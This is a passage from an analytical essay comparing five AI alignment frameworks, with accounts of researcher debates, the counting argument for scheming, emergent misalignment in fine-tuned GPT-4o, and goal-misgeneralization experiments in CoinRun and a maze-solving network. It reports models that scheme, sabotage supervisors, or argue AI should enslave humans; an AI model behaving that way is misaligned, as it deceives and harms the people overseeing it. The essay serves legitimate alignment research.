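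*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) judged the guarantees then available "pretty weak" but considered the approach promising. The later bandit results are stronger, but they cover narrow problems. Neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences and are common in the real world. CORAL hopes its work on agents that reason about their own thinking will help with this.

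The theory is also far removed from the neural networks that companies train. One reader expected that any version able to compete with language models would amount to a change in fine-tuning that made the models generalize more cautiously. Kosoy guesses that capable agents will approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal, so understanding the ideal will help people understand those agents. One critic doubted this because the first dangerous AI systems may not be very coherent. No experiment has yet tested her guess on a large trained model.

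Few people can judge these arguments because the mathematics is so hard to learn. Diffractor warned readers of the first posts that they would have to learn many new concepts that build on one another. In 2023, someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. A note on the original introduction now directs newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* because the 2020 posts use obsolete notation and weren't written for teaching.

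## Do the frameworks compete, or do they answer different questions?

A reader who knows each framework's main claims and what would count against them can roughly compare infra-Bayesianism with the other four frameworks without reading the proofs.

| Framework | What it explains | Kind of claim | Systems it covers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | When training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective, and why that may be the wrong objective | Empirical, but dependent on a disputed definition of search | Trained systems in general | Very capable systems that handle varied tasks without searching, or that reliably learn the intended objective |
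| Shard theory | How rewards shape an agent's values | Empirical, in terms that are partly a choice of description | People, and agents trained by reinforcement learning | Agents that pursue one goal in every context, whatever the contexts in which they earned reward |
| Simulator theory | Why one language model can act like many different characters | Mostly a choice of description for base models, but empirical for assistants | Base models and, less certainly, assistants | A model that steers text towards the same end whichever character is speaking |
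| Natural abstractions | Why different learners come to share concepts | Empirical (universality) and mathematical (natural latents) | Most systems that learn about the world | Systems that predict the world as well as people do, using concepts that have no human equivalent |
| Infra-Bayesianism | How an agent should learn and decide when the truth isn't among its hypotheses | Mathematical, plus a guess that capable agents approximate the ideal | Idealized agents | For the guess, agents that become more capable without coming closer to the ideal |

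No observation can refute a theorem, so for natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism the last column covers only the claims about real systems. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme failure of natural abstraction, in which a human concept translated into a system's internal terms is too long to fit in the system. The failure could also be partial. One critic expects AI systems to share the concept of an electron but perhaps to have no concept like "easy to understand", because ease isn't a feature of the environment.

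When a framework is partly a choice of description, people can easily mistake a good fit for evidence. LawrenceC, an alignment researcher who summarised shard theory in nine theses in December 2022, pointed out that you can split almost any agent's policy into fragments active in different situations, even if the agent is perfectly rational and has a single goal. Finding such fragments is therefore evidence for shard theory only if they also value different things, as a juice shard and a candy shard would.

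### Where the frameworks conflict

Five frameworks make ten pairs. Two of the pairs clearly conflict, and a third may.

Mesa-optimization and shard theory can give conflicting accounts of the same agent. AXRP introduced its interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Turner made the disagreement more specific in a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, where he imagined an agent that always starts on the left of a maze and has to reach a red exit somewhere on the right. He expected it to learn separate tendencies to go right and to go to red things, rather than a search for the exit driven by one "globally activated mesa-objective". It would competently go right when nothing red was visible and towards red when something was. Turner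 called this an informal prediction and said shard theory wasn't yet ready to make precise ones.

The two frameworks may still agree about where very capable agents end up. One of the nine theses is that shards with a specific goal, which act strategically in all contexts, will eventually take control. A shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from the sweet shop. The candy shard then never becomes active, so it never gets reinforced. LawrenceC illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a score s_i and the agent follows its advice with probability

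p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Two shards with equal scores each determine the agent's action half the time. If reinforcement raises the strategic shard's score by 3 and leaves the other's unchanged, the strategic shard determines the action about 95% of the time. If its score rises by 5 instead, the figure is more than 99%, and the agent has nearly become a mesa-optimizer with one objective. On this version of shard theory, the disagreement is about how long an agent keeps several competing values and how it loses them.

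It also depends on how much training can select for. LawrenceC argued that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer proxies match the reward on all of them, so values that don't match the reward tend to disappear. Turner replied that training can only reinforce what an agent does. Suppose a glitch in the game *StarCraft* gave a huge reward for one exact sequence of 300 actions. An agent would almost certainly never find that sequence, so training wouldn't favour agents that used it. Both points seem right, but they apply to different cases. Varied tasks remove proxies that fail often, but they can't remove one that fails only in situations the agent never reaches.

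Mesa-optimization and simulator theory disagree about where a chatbot's goals are. If the goals belong to a character, they should change when the model plays someone else, but if they belong to the network itself, they should stay the same whichever character is speaking. The same goal in the same model can't do both. But a model could start as a simulator and acquire an objective of its own in later training, a possibility that janus and Marks and colleagues both left open.

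What developers should do depends partly on which view is right. If an assistant misbehaves because of its character, they can try to give it a better one, but if an objective behind the character is responsible, a better character may only hide the problem. This is partly why some people who worry about AI takeover are unimpressed by experiments on bad characters. One commenter said he was worried about a system that sabotages its supervisors because sabotage helps it achieve a goal, not one that does so because it is playing a villain.

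A third possible conflict is between simulator theory and shard theory. Both imply that a model's behaviour depends on context, but they emphasise different parts of the context. Suppose training rewards a chatbot for praising users' short stories. A shard theorist might expect the habit to become active whenever the model processes a short story someone has shared, while a simulator theorist would expect it only when the model is playing the Assistant. To tell the two apart, someone could have the model write a scene in which a harsh critic reads a beginner's story aloud. If the critic is unusually kind, the habit isn't confined to the Assistant. The result would be only weak evidence, though, because nobody has specified how widely a shard should generalise.

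### Where they fit together

Natural abstractions and shard theory can both be true. Another of LawrenceC's nine theses is that most shards care about concepts in the agent's model of the world, not raw sensations. The baby's shard, for example, is for juice rather than a particular pattern of light. Shard theory doesn't explain which concepts the model will contain, but natural abstractions is a theory of that. Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds would be much harder to carry out if the AI had no concept close to "diamond". Still, either theory could be true without the other. An agent could have many shards for things no human has a word for, or it could share all our concepts and pursue a single goal.

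Mesa-optimization combines with natural abstractions in a similar way, as in the plan to retarget a network's search, and so does simulator theory. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* attributes the success of character training partly to human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" being real features of the range of characters a model can play, so training can select for them fairly easily. A believer in natural abstractions would expect this, at least for concepts that show up in many kinds of text.

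Infra-Bayesianism is about how an ideal agent should choose, while mesa-optimization, shard theory and simulator theory are about what training produces. A mesa-optimizer could plan for the worst case or the average one, since either counts as search. Kosoy guesses that capable agents approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal. If so, there is some tension with shard theory, which would need an explanation of how a collection of shards comes to do this. In simulator theory, the guess would apply to the simulated characters, if at all, and many of them make bad decisions.

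Infra-Bayesianism has more in common with natural abstractions, since both are mainly theories of idealized learners. In a review of the 2023 critique of natural abstractions, Kosoy wrote that the research needed more learning theory. She argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, someone has to work out which ones a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation.

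She also saw a connection to a theorem she had conjectured for infra-Bayesian physicalism, the version in which an agent has no special place in its own model of the world. The conjecture is that two such agents in the same universe, with access to similar information, should eventually reach similar beliefs. She noted that this fails for agents whose models give them a special place, because their different points of view bias them differently.

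Kosoy acknowledged that the conjecture would not establish natural abstractions. It would show that the agents come to believe in the same world, but they might still describe it with quite different concepts. To get shared concepts, she suggested comparing the languages in which agents write down their beliefs. An agent that learns efficiently probably needs a language that builds complex descriptions from simple reusable parts. Wentworth's diagrams of how variables depend on one another were one candidate, though she expected the real language to be somewhat different. Her proposal for joining the two theories is concrete, but she stated it only informally.

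### One case, five frameworks

The frameworks differ more in how much they commit to than the table suggests. Emergent misalignment, in which a chat model behaves badly in general after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, illustrates this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the general misbehaviour largely disappeared.

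Simulator theory implies the most here. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that people who insert security holes unasked are more likely to be malicious. This also covers the security course, since a teacher who writes such code for a class probably isn't malicious. But simulator theory gives no figure for how often the model should misbehave, and hardly anyone used it to predict the result beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to anticipate the result. One advocate of simulator theory conceded that nobody guided by it had published the effect first, but he pointed to a passage he had written more than a year earlier. In it, he warned that a base model has already learned many forms of human manipulation, which reinforcement learning could reward. His warning came close, but he didn't say that narrow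 training on code would affect the model's behavior more broadly.

**Shard theory** fits either result. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever computations produced the insecure code. If these are active only during coding, the misbehaviour should stay in coding, and if they include something more general, it should spread. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that the insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, which a simple villain would presumably have agreed to. Shard theory can explain this by treating refusal as a separate influence that explicit requests activate and the fine-tuning left alone, though this too is an explanation after the fact.

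**Natural abstractions** also fits either result. If the model already has a concept of "malicious", fine-tuning can use it, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same small set of directions already present in the model before fine-tuning. But "insecure code" is presumably a natural concept too, so the theory would have fit equally well if the model had misbehaved only in its code. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* lists the origin of such a general concept of evil as an open problem, which a theory of natural abstractions should eventually be able to solve.

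**Mesa-optimization** predicts even less about the outcome, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the training examples and the framework doesn't specify which objective a network will learn. The malicious answers also don't show that the network is searching for anything. If anything, they are evidence against deceptive alignment in this model, since a network hiding a harmful objective would be unlikely to say that AI should enslave people.

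**Infra-Bayesianism** is silent, since nobody has shown that a fine-tuned language model resembles the agents it describes.

Only simulator theory therefore made claims that this case could have seriously undermined, and even that theory needs additions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning both shifts the model towards worse characters and damages its ability to keep characters distinct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written texts about villains did not reliably make models misbehave, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. A simulator theorist could reply that only the answers, being in the Assistant's voice, are evidence about the Assistant. That is reasonable, but Vetter and colleagues also considered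 it possible that model-generated phrasing was responsible for the difference.

### Different questions or different languages?

Most pairs of the five frameworks address different questions, so a person could accept both without contradiction. This includes every pair with natural abstractions or infra-Bayesianism in it. But for Turner's maze agent and for a chatbot's goals, two frameworks lead to different answers about the same system, so a person can't accept all five without contradiction.

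Another possible explanation is that researchers are asking the same question in vocabularies that don't translate into each other. Kuhn called two scientific theories incommensurable when no neutral language could express both without losing something. Anthis read one argument about shard theory partly in this way. Paul Christiano had replied to Turner's essay on reward, and Anthis thought the two were looking for the most useful definitions of "reward" and "optimization" more than they were making opposite claims. He suggested that shard theorists were building a language in which someone could later state a theory. He compared this to the diagrams and notation that statisticians developed for causes, which let them state causal claims clearly enough to test.

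Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, gives the fullest account of such a gap. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argued that machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers had long used different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts for dividing up their subject. In the machine-learning ontology, a programmer gave an agent a goal by setting its reward function, so telling an AI what to do in ordinary language made no sense as a way of giving it a goal. Language models then made such instructions routine. Ngo counts that as a win for the alignment ontology, though he thinks machine-learning researchers have adopted "instructions" without working out why a model follows them.

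Ngo also thinks translation can damage an idea. Some alignment researchers presented inner misalignment to machine-learning researchers as "goal misgeneralization". He thinks this term wrongly suggests that there is a well-defined correct way to generalize, which the agent misses. In the maze with red doors, for example, the programmers know which goal they meant, but nothing in the training data makes it the correct one.

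Ngo was writing mostly about the gap between two communities, not about the five frameworks. But he adds in a footnote that the concept of a persona fits neither ontology. He also thinks a gap still separates janus and nostalgebraist from the safety researchers at AI companies, even where those researchers have adopted some of the pair's ideas. If he is right, simulator theory and mesa-optimization are hard to compare partly because one is about characters and the other about objectives.

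Several readers objected. The commenter leogao called the persona work "unfalsifiable just so stories" and thought it had produced nothing of value, which would leave nothing to translate. This objection is too strong, because simulator theory does imply that the security course should make a difference, and a null result would have counted against it. Another reader guessed that the theory had helped guide the research on emergent misalignment. But the advocate who conceded that nobody had published the effect first had asked two of the researchers involved, who said they had read "Simulators" but had not used it to choose their experiments.

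One reader also objected that janus's disagreements with Anthropic might not be about ontology. If a dispute over what "alignment" means counts as a difference in ontology, the reader argued, so does every disagreement in the field. This seems to me the most damaging objection, and the two clearest conflicts support it. The same reader worried that sorting researchers into camps would polarise them.

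Turner stated his prediction about the maze in the vocabulary of mesa-optimization, and Marks and colleagues described both views of a chatbot's goals in one set of terms. Different vocabularies slow comparison, but they didn't prevent it in these cases.

Ngo's advice would make comparison even rarer. He regrets spending so much effort making alignment concepts clear to machine-learning researchers, and now thinks new ideas need protection from the dominant ontology until they are strong enough to replace it. He accepts that outsiders are good at pushing alignment researchers to be precise and to use existing literature. Several of the frameworks have lacked that pressure. For example, shard theory still has no precise definition of a shard, and mesa-optimization has no agreed test for search.

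## How far have the authors engaged with one another's work?

In Kosoy's suggestions for natural abstractions and Turner's comment about mesa-objectives, one framework's founder responds to another's ideas. Several longer exchanges took place between 2022 and 2024, and people changed their minds in some of them. Many of these exchanges involved Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022 and didn't found any of the five frameworks.

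### The "hard bits"

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asked whether each of more than a dozen approaches to alignment would help with what he considered the central problem. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, while its alignment would not. He called this the sharp left turn and compared it to human evolution, which selected people for having children, though humans went on to invent birth control.

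Soares counted at least nine approaches that assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. He thought natural abstractions did better. He doubted that the approach would succeed, but if it did, people might be able to recognise a system's concepts even after its way of thinking had changed. He also credited Kosoy with working on relevant confusions, though he warned that he would be especially cursory about her research. He criticised a plan Hubinger had described in conversation, which was to find a training method that makes systems both capable and aligned and then publish it. Soares was mostly judging research agendas, so his verdicts are weak evidence about whether the underlying frameworks are true.

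Soares wrote most of the essay as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and several of the real ones replied with corrections. Wentworth said he had never spent much time on the project that his imaginary counterpart described as his main work. Only Stuart Armstrong's section was made of real quotations, and Soares had checked it with him. Even so, Armstrong replied that he had failed to communicate what he was doing. Soares thought Armstrong's idea was that an AI should ask people about ambiguous data. Armstrong called that a minor part of a plan to have the AI generate several interpretations of its reward data, including some that humanity would survive.

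One reader objected that the essay criticized imaginary paraphrases, while a later reviewer praised it for engaging with other people's research in a way that was "quite rare in the field". Both had a point, since the dialogues were often inaccurate but got researchers to say publicly what they thought of the sharp left turn. Rohin Shah thought it unlikely and found it hard to understand why Soares was so confident. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%.

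Paul Christiano, whose group was trying to train a model to report what it knows, wrote the longest reply. Soares had argued that the reporting component would stop working when the model's abilities increased sharply. Christiano asked for an example of the kind of thinking that would make it fail. He listed four ways a model might gain abilities without gradient descent, such as searching for good policies internally or reasoning about how to think better, and saw no fatal problem in any of them.

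Wentworth objected that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem concretely wasn't the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he didn't mean "formal", and that he only wanted examples of the difficulty and of the approaches it would defeat. Wentworth apparently replied, "I basically buy it." The exchange changed a framework founder's mind about how to do research, but it didn't affect any claim of natural abstractions.

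Pope's reply came closer to comparing frameworks, because Hubinger and colleagues had also used evolution as an analogy for training. Pope argued that evolution shaped people's reward circuitry and learning process, and that their values then came from what they learned during their lives. He wouldn't expect someone who grew up fond of dogs, for example, to wipe dogs out after suddenly becoming very powerful. He would therefore predict how an AI's goals will relate to its training mainly from how individual people form values. He gave this evidence a weight of about 66%, evolution 4%, and other sources, such as economics and existing machine-learning results, the remaining 30%.

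A reader objected that people all have much the same reward circuitry, whereas the designers of an AI would have to find a reward that works. Someone replied that people born blind still develop human values, so the process can't be very delicate. This only partly answers the objection, which was about changes to the reward. Blindness changes what a person perceives but leaves most of the reward circuitry alone.

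### Diamonds, and inner and outer alignment

Shard theory soon became the subject of a dispute too. Turner had shown someone a draft of an essay, and they had bet that his approach would look more orthodox once he worked out the specifics. In response he wrote *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about how simple training methods could produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. In the story, the training can succeed even if the AI kills everyone. Making diamonds the goal avoids the question of what people want but still tests whether trainers can give an AI a goal they have chosen.

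Turner presented his own theory in a format called "training stories", which he took from Hubinger, a rival. In his story, trainers reward an agent for approaching diamonds, perhaps between 50 and 1,000 times. An occasional mistaken reward does little harm, since it only slightly strengthens some irrelevant habit, like turning around near a wall. The agent ends up with a strong diamond shard among many others. When it becomes able to reflect on its own values, it settles on a compromise among its shards that still includes making diamonds.

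Soares called the proposal admirably concrete, but argued in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that this training would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. He argued that the agent would never learn to think as long as training was only about diamonds, and that adding tasks that required thinking would also reinforce drives unrelated to diamonds.

Turner agreed that the diamond shard might form badly. But if it was strong by the time the agent could reflect, he expected it to last, because the agent would foresee that giving up diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds. Soares also pointed out that an AI that makes a few diamonds is much easier to get than one that makes as many as possible. Turner said he had never claimed to produce a maximizer, and in December he added a note to the essay saying so. The exchange clarified Turner's claim but left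 open whether the diamond shard would survive the training that makes the agent intelligent, which was Soares's main worry.

In another essay that year, Turner criticised the distinction between inner and outer alignment from "Risks from Learned Optimization". Taken strictly, outer alignment requires an objective that scores every possible plan correctly, since a powerful optimizer will look for plans that the objective overrates. Inner alignment requires the system to adopt exactly that objective. Turner thought these were two extremely hard problems that nobody needed to solve. If reward works by strengthening computations, trainers only have to reward the agent well in the situations it encounters.

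Some readers doubted that this avoided the difficulty. One argued that the diamond story still needs the agent to behave well in situations unlike any its trainers rewarded. Another asked how anyone could find out in advance whether good values form as easily as the story requires. Turner replied that rewarding the agent carefully during training is still a far weaker requirement than scoring every imaginable plan correctly. That seems right, but if the reward has to specify less, more depends on how the agent generalises from it, and inner alignment was always largely about this kind of generalisation.

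### Counting the ways to scheme

In February 2024, Pope and Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, challenged another argument associated with mesa-optimization, the counting argument for scheming. A scheming model behaves well in training in order to gain power later, much as a deceptively aligned model does. According to the counting argument, which Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a 2023 report, many possible goals would give a model a reason to scheme and relatively few would not, so training may well produce a schemer.

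Belrose and Pope answered that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 possible inputs, and training gives it the correct answers for 900 of them. There are 2^124 ways to answer the other 124, and only one gets them all right. If every way were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on new inputs, but real networks often do much better.

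Hubinger replied that they were counting the wrong things. He wanted to count the programs or parameter settings that produce each pattern of answers, instead of the patterns themselves. Imagine choosing programs by generating long random strings of bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to write down gets about 2^−20 of the strings. A table of all 1,024 answers takes at least 1,024 bits, so the 2^124 tables that fit the training data get at most

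2^124 × 2^−1024 = 2^−900

between them. The simple rule is therefore overwhelmingly more likely, and this way of counting correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

The reply shows that counting arguments can work in general, but not that scheming is likely. Someone would still have to show that schemers are simpler than honest models or take up more of the parameter space. Belrose and Pope were sceptical, partly because they rejected the idea that a goal is a separate component that training could replace without changing the rest of the network. The two sides didn't reach agreement, but Hubinger's version of the argument identified a quantity that researchers could try to estimate.

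### The 2023 critique of natural abstractions

The most thorough engagement with any of the frameworks was a long review of natural abstractions, published in March 2023 by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, none of whom had founded a framework. Chan, writing as LawrenceC, had summarised shard theory a few months earlier. Wentworth had developed the theory of natural abstractions over many posts, usually with informal proofs, and readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Jenner wrote most of the review and worked out how to separate the theory's main claims. Chan wrote a formal proof of the telephone theorem, and Lang proved a harder result that generalises a classical theorem in statistics. The three reviewers checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft.

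Lang's theorem shows that, in a system of many variables, if a small summary captures everything the data reveals about the underlying parameters, then most of the variables must follow an "exponential family", a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution and is relatively easy to calculate with. Wentworth had hoped to prove something similar about natural abstractions, and had mentioned a proof in a 2022 update. He told the reviewers privately that the proof was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false, and they published this in their review.

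They also found gaps that better proofs would not fill. One was that the theory measures how much information a system has but not how the system represents it, so a translation between two systems' concepts may exist but be impossible to compute. This is a serious omission if natural abstractions are supposed to make an AI's concepts understandable to people. Wentworth agreed completely and said this gap had been his main focus for the previous month.

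He also agreed that theorems about infinite systems weren't enough, and that he had been "a bit overexcited" in relying on intuitions from physics and treating small summaries as nearly proved. He rejected the objection that his results depend on how an observer divides up a system, and that disagreement continued in the comments.

The reviewers also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had started developing the mathematics to test his hypothesis, and in April, September and December 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running tests soon. By early 2023 there had been no major ones. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when he could learn something from them, not to produce an impressive proof for other people.

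This was part of a broader defence of his informal style. He thought researchers should formalise an idea only once they had found the right way to do it, because making the wrong idea precise wastes time. In his view, academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, even when this slows the search for truth. He was trying to find the right pieces quickly and would worry about defensible proofs once he had them all. Until then, he didn't think it was important to help others find mistakes in formal details he already expected to change.

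One reviewer agreed with Wentworth about academia, and admitted adding things to papers only to make them easier to defend. But the reviewer thought more precision would help Wentworth himself reach true results faster, and warned that people can think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. The reviewer also said that much of Wentworth's writing gave the impression that most of the theoretical work was already done, when extending the theory to finite systems would probably be most of that work. Wentworth conceded that the extension had turned out harder than he expected and wrote, "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!"

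His defence is reasonable for someone working alone on an unfinished theory, but less so when other people are deciding whether to join the project. Jenner had wanted to write the review partly because many newcomers were excited about natural abstractions and some overestimated its progress. Without precise statements, they had little chance of noticing that a result was missing or that a proof had failed. Jenner later doubted that the review had been very useful, but it prompted Kosoy's comments about learning theory, in which the founder of one framework engaged with another.

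### Soares on Wentworth, and Wentworth on Yudkowsky

Soares published a review of Wentworth's research on 28 March 2023. He sympathized with the aim, having independently had a similar idea at MIRI, but thought Wentworth oversold his technical results. The two had arranged to share a flight across the United States, and Soares kept asking questions during the journey, which delays stretched to about 36 hours.

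One question was about Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob then refuses one in which he loses $1 and Alice gains $3. Together, the two deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that sufficiently capable traders would accept both deals, or agree in advance to compensate whoever lost. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, and later said that the written version didn't misrepresent his views in any important way.

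They made less progress on natural abstractions. Wentworth had a theorem about information that many parts of a system share, such as the features common to windows. Soares found that it only worked with infinitely many variables, and objected that there are only finitely many windows. He considered this fatal to the theorem as it stood, though he thought someone could probably repair it. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 results cover a finite number of parts and include error bounds. The reviews may not have prompted this work, since Wentworth said in 2023 that he was already working on finite systems.

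In June 2024, Wentworth looked for a "delta" between himself and other researchers, a small difference in belief whose consequences would account for most of their other disagreements. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right, and said that if so, a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable.

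Yudkowsky thought more of the disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any goal its builders intend. Wentworth replied that they largely agreed about that, and that this was why he was "nowhere near as optimistic as Quintin" (Quintin Pope). Wentworth founded natural abstractions and Pope is a founder of shard theory, but Wentworth stated this major disagreement in a single clause while explaining how he differed from Yudkowsky. He wrote a similar post about Christiano, but neither post compares natural abstractions with any of the other four frameworks.

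### Who answered whom?

| Exchange | Critic | Founder of a rival framework? | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left turn, 2022 | Soares | No | Commentary | Wentworth accepted Christiano's point about concrete examples |
| Diamonds, 2022 | Soares | No | Commentary | Turner clarified his claim |
| Inner and outer alignment, 2022 | Turner | Yes | Commentary | No agreement |
| Natural abstractions, March 2023 | Chan, Lang and Jenner | No | Formal proofs and commentary | Wentworth conceded several points |
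| Markets and windows, March 2023 | Soares | No | Conversation and commentary | Wentworth dropped his argument about markets |
| Counting arguments, 2024 | Belrose and Pope | Yes (Pope) | Commentary | No agreement |
| Deltas, 2024 | Wentworth | Yes, but replying to Yudkowsky | Commentary | No agreement |

The clearest concessions went to people who weren't promoting a rival framework, and in two cases the critics had talked to Wentworth at length before publishing. Seven exchanges are too few to tell whether this is a better way to criticise a theory or whether Wentworth just concedes points more readily than most people.

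Much of the effort also went into arguing with MIRI. One reader asked Turner why he focused so much on Yudkowsky and MIRI when shard theorists hadn't addressed many of the reader's own concerns. Another commenter thought the focus was reasonable because MIRI had been so influential. After long discussions with Yudkowsky, Ngo concluded that more debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. He thought it would be more productive to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to derive its conclusions independently.

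Third parties have made most of the more recent comparisons. Gillen and Chiang, for example, compared condensation with natural latents. But the frameworks' founders still revise their claims in response to criticism, as Turner's 2025 concession about reward-seeking shows.

Founders of rival frameworks have occasionally worked together. Hubinger and Turner co-wrote a 2023 paper, led by Nina Panickssery, on steering vectors for the language model Llama 2. The technique could work whether or not the model contains shards or a mesa-objective, so the two researchers could collaborate without settling their disagreement.

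The founders of mesa-optimization, shard theory and natural abstractions have read and publicly answered serious criticism, so "lack of engagement" is too strong a description of those three frameworks. It fits Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism better, which comes up only briefly in these exchanges. The founders of all five frameworks have seldom agreed on an observation that would count against one of them. A maze experiment by Turner and others is a partial exception, because people registered their predictions in advance.

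## Can one experiment test several frameworks at once?

Researchers from two rival frameworks contributed to the maze experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which used a rebuilt version of the maze, credits the idea to Hubinger. In 2019 he proposed training an agent to reach an object that is always in the same place and then moving the object. He wanted a clear example of a network that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built such mazes and trained agents on them. In 2023, Turner's team took one of these agents and looked for shards inside it.

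### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's goal has misgeneralized when the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but seems to pursue something else. An agent that just walks into walls has lost its skills instead. To tell the two apart, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

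The first number averages over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed rules d for choosing moves, which need not serve any goal. In both, η is the prior probability. If the reward is low and the first number is larger than the second, the goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was millions of times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal as if it was following a fixed rule. When an agent had only memorised a route and got stuck once its starting point changed, the calculation gave about a 7% chance that it was pursuing a goal.

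This calculation uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether an agent searches internally. Hubinger's proposal assumed that a network needs some internal search before it can have an objective that fails to generalise. Rohin Shah replied that learned heuristics could generalise well too. Langosco and colleagues agree that goals can misgeneralise without mesa-optimisation, and say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimisation.

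One of those experiments used CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it. Shah and colleagues got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere.

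The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. The predicted reward was highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two components had apparently learned different proxies, "be at the wall" for predicting reward and "go right" for choosing actions. Anyone who wants to attribute a single objective to such a system has to decide which component defines it.

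### The maze network and the predictions

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that Turner's team studied. It is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image. It receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image and has no memory of earlier steps. It controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

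Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks of this design, each with the cheese always placed within a top-right region, ranging from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. Turner's team chose the network trained with the 5 × 5 region. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. The team concentrated on mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a junction.

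Before publishing any results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to assign probabilities to three descriptions of the network. It might have a "single mesa objective" that it plans over, several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either. Readers who answered with numbers gave the single objective between 0.5% and 80%. One gave 60% to several goals, and another gave 99% to something weirder.

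The three options set two frameworks against each other, but they came with no agreed test. Another question was how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. One reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a percentage. The complaint was fair, because the answer depended on the judgement of shard theorists. Other questions had answers that anyone could check, such as whether the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, with the other distances held fixed.

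### Did straight-line distance matter?

The straight-line question came from shard theory's most distinctive prediction about the maze. Suppose an agent has one objective, to get the cheese, and prefers to get it sooner. If the cheese is k steps away, its value to the agent is

V = 10γ^k

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Only the number of steps matters. Cheese ten steps along a straight corridor is worth as much as cheese ten steps away behind a wall, even if the second piece is just two squares from the mouse.

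In training, the mouse had usually been close to the cheese, both in a straight line and by route, shortly before the reward came. Turner therefore expected nearby cheese to attract the mouse more strongly even when a wall made the route long. He had proposed testing this before the project began, though the team recorded the prediction only privately.

The team fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 mazes:

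P(mouse reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

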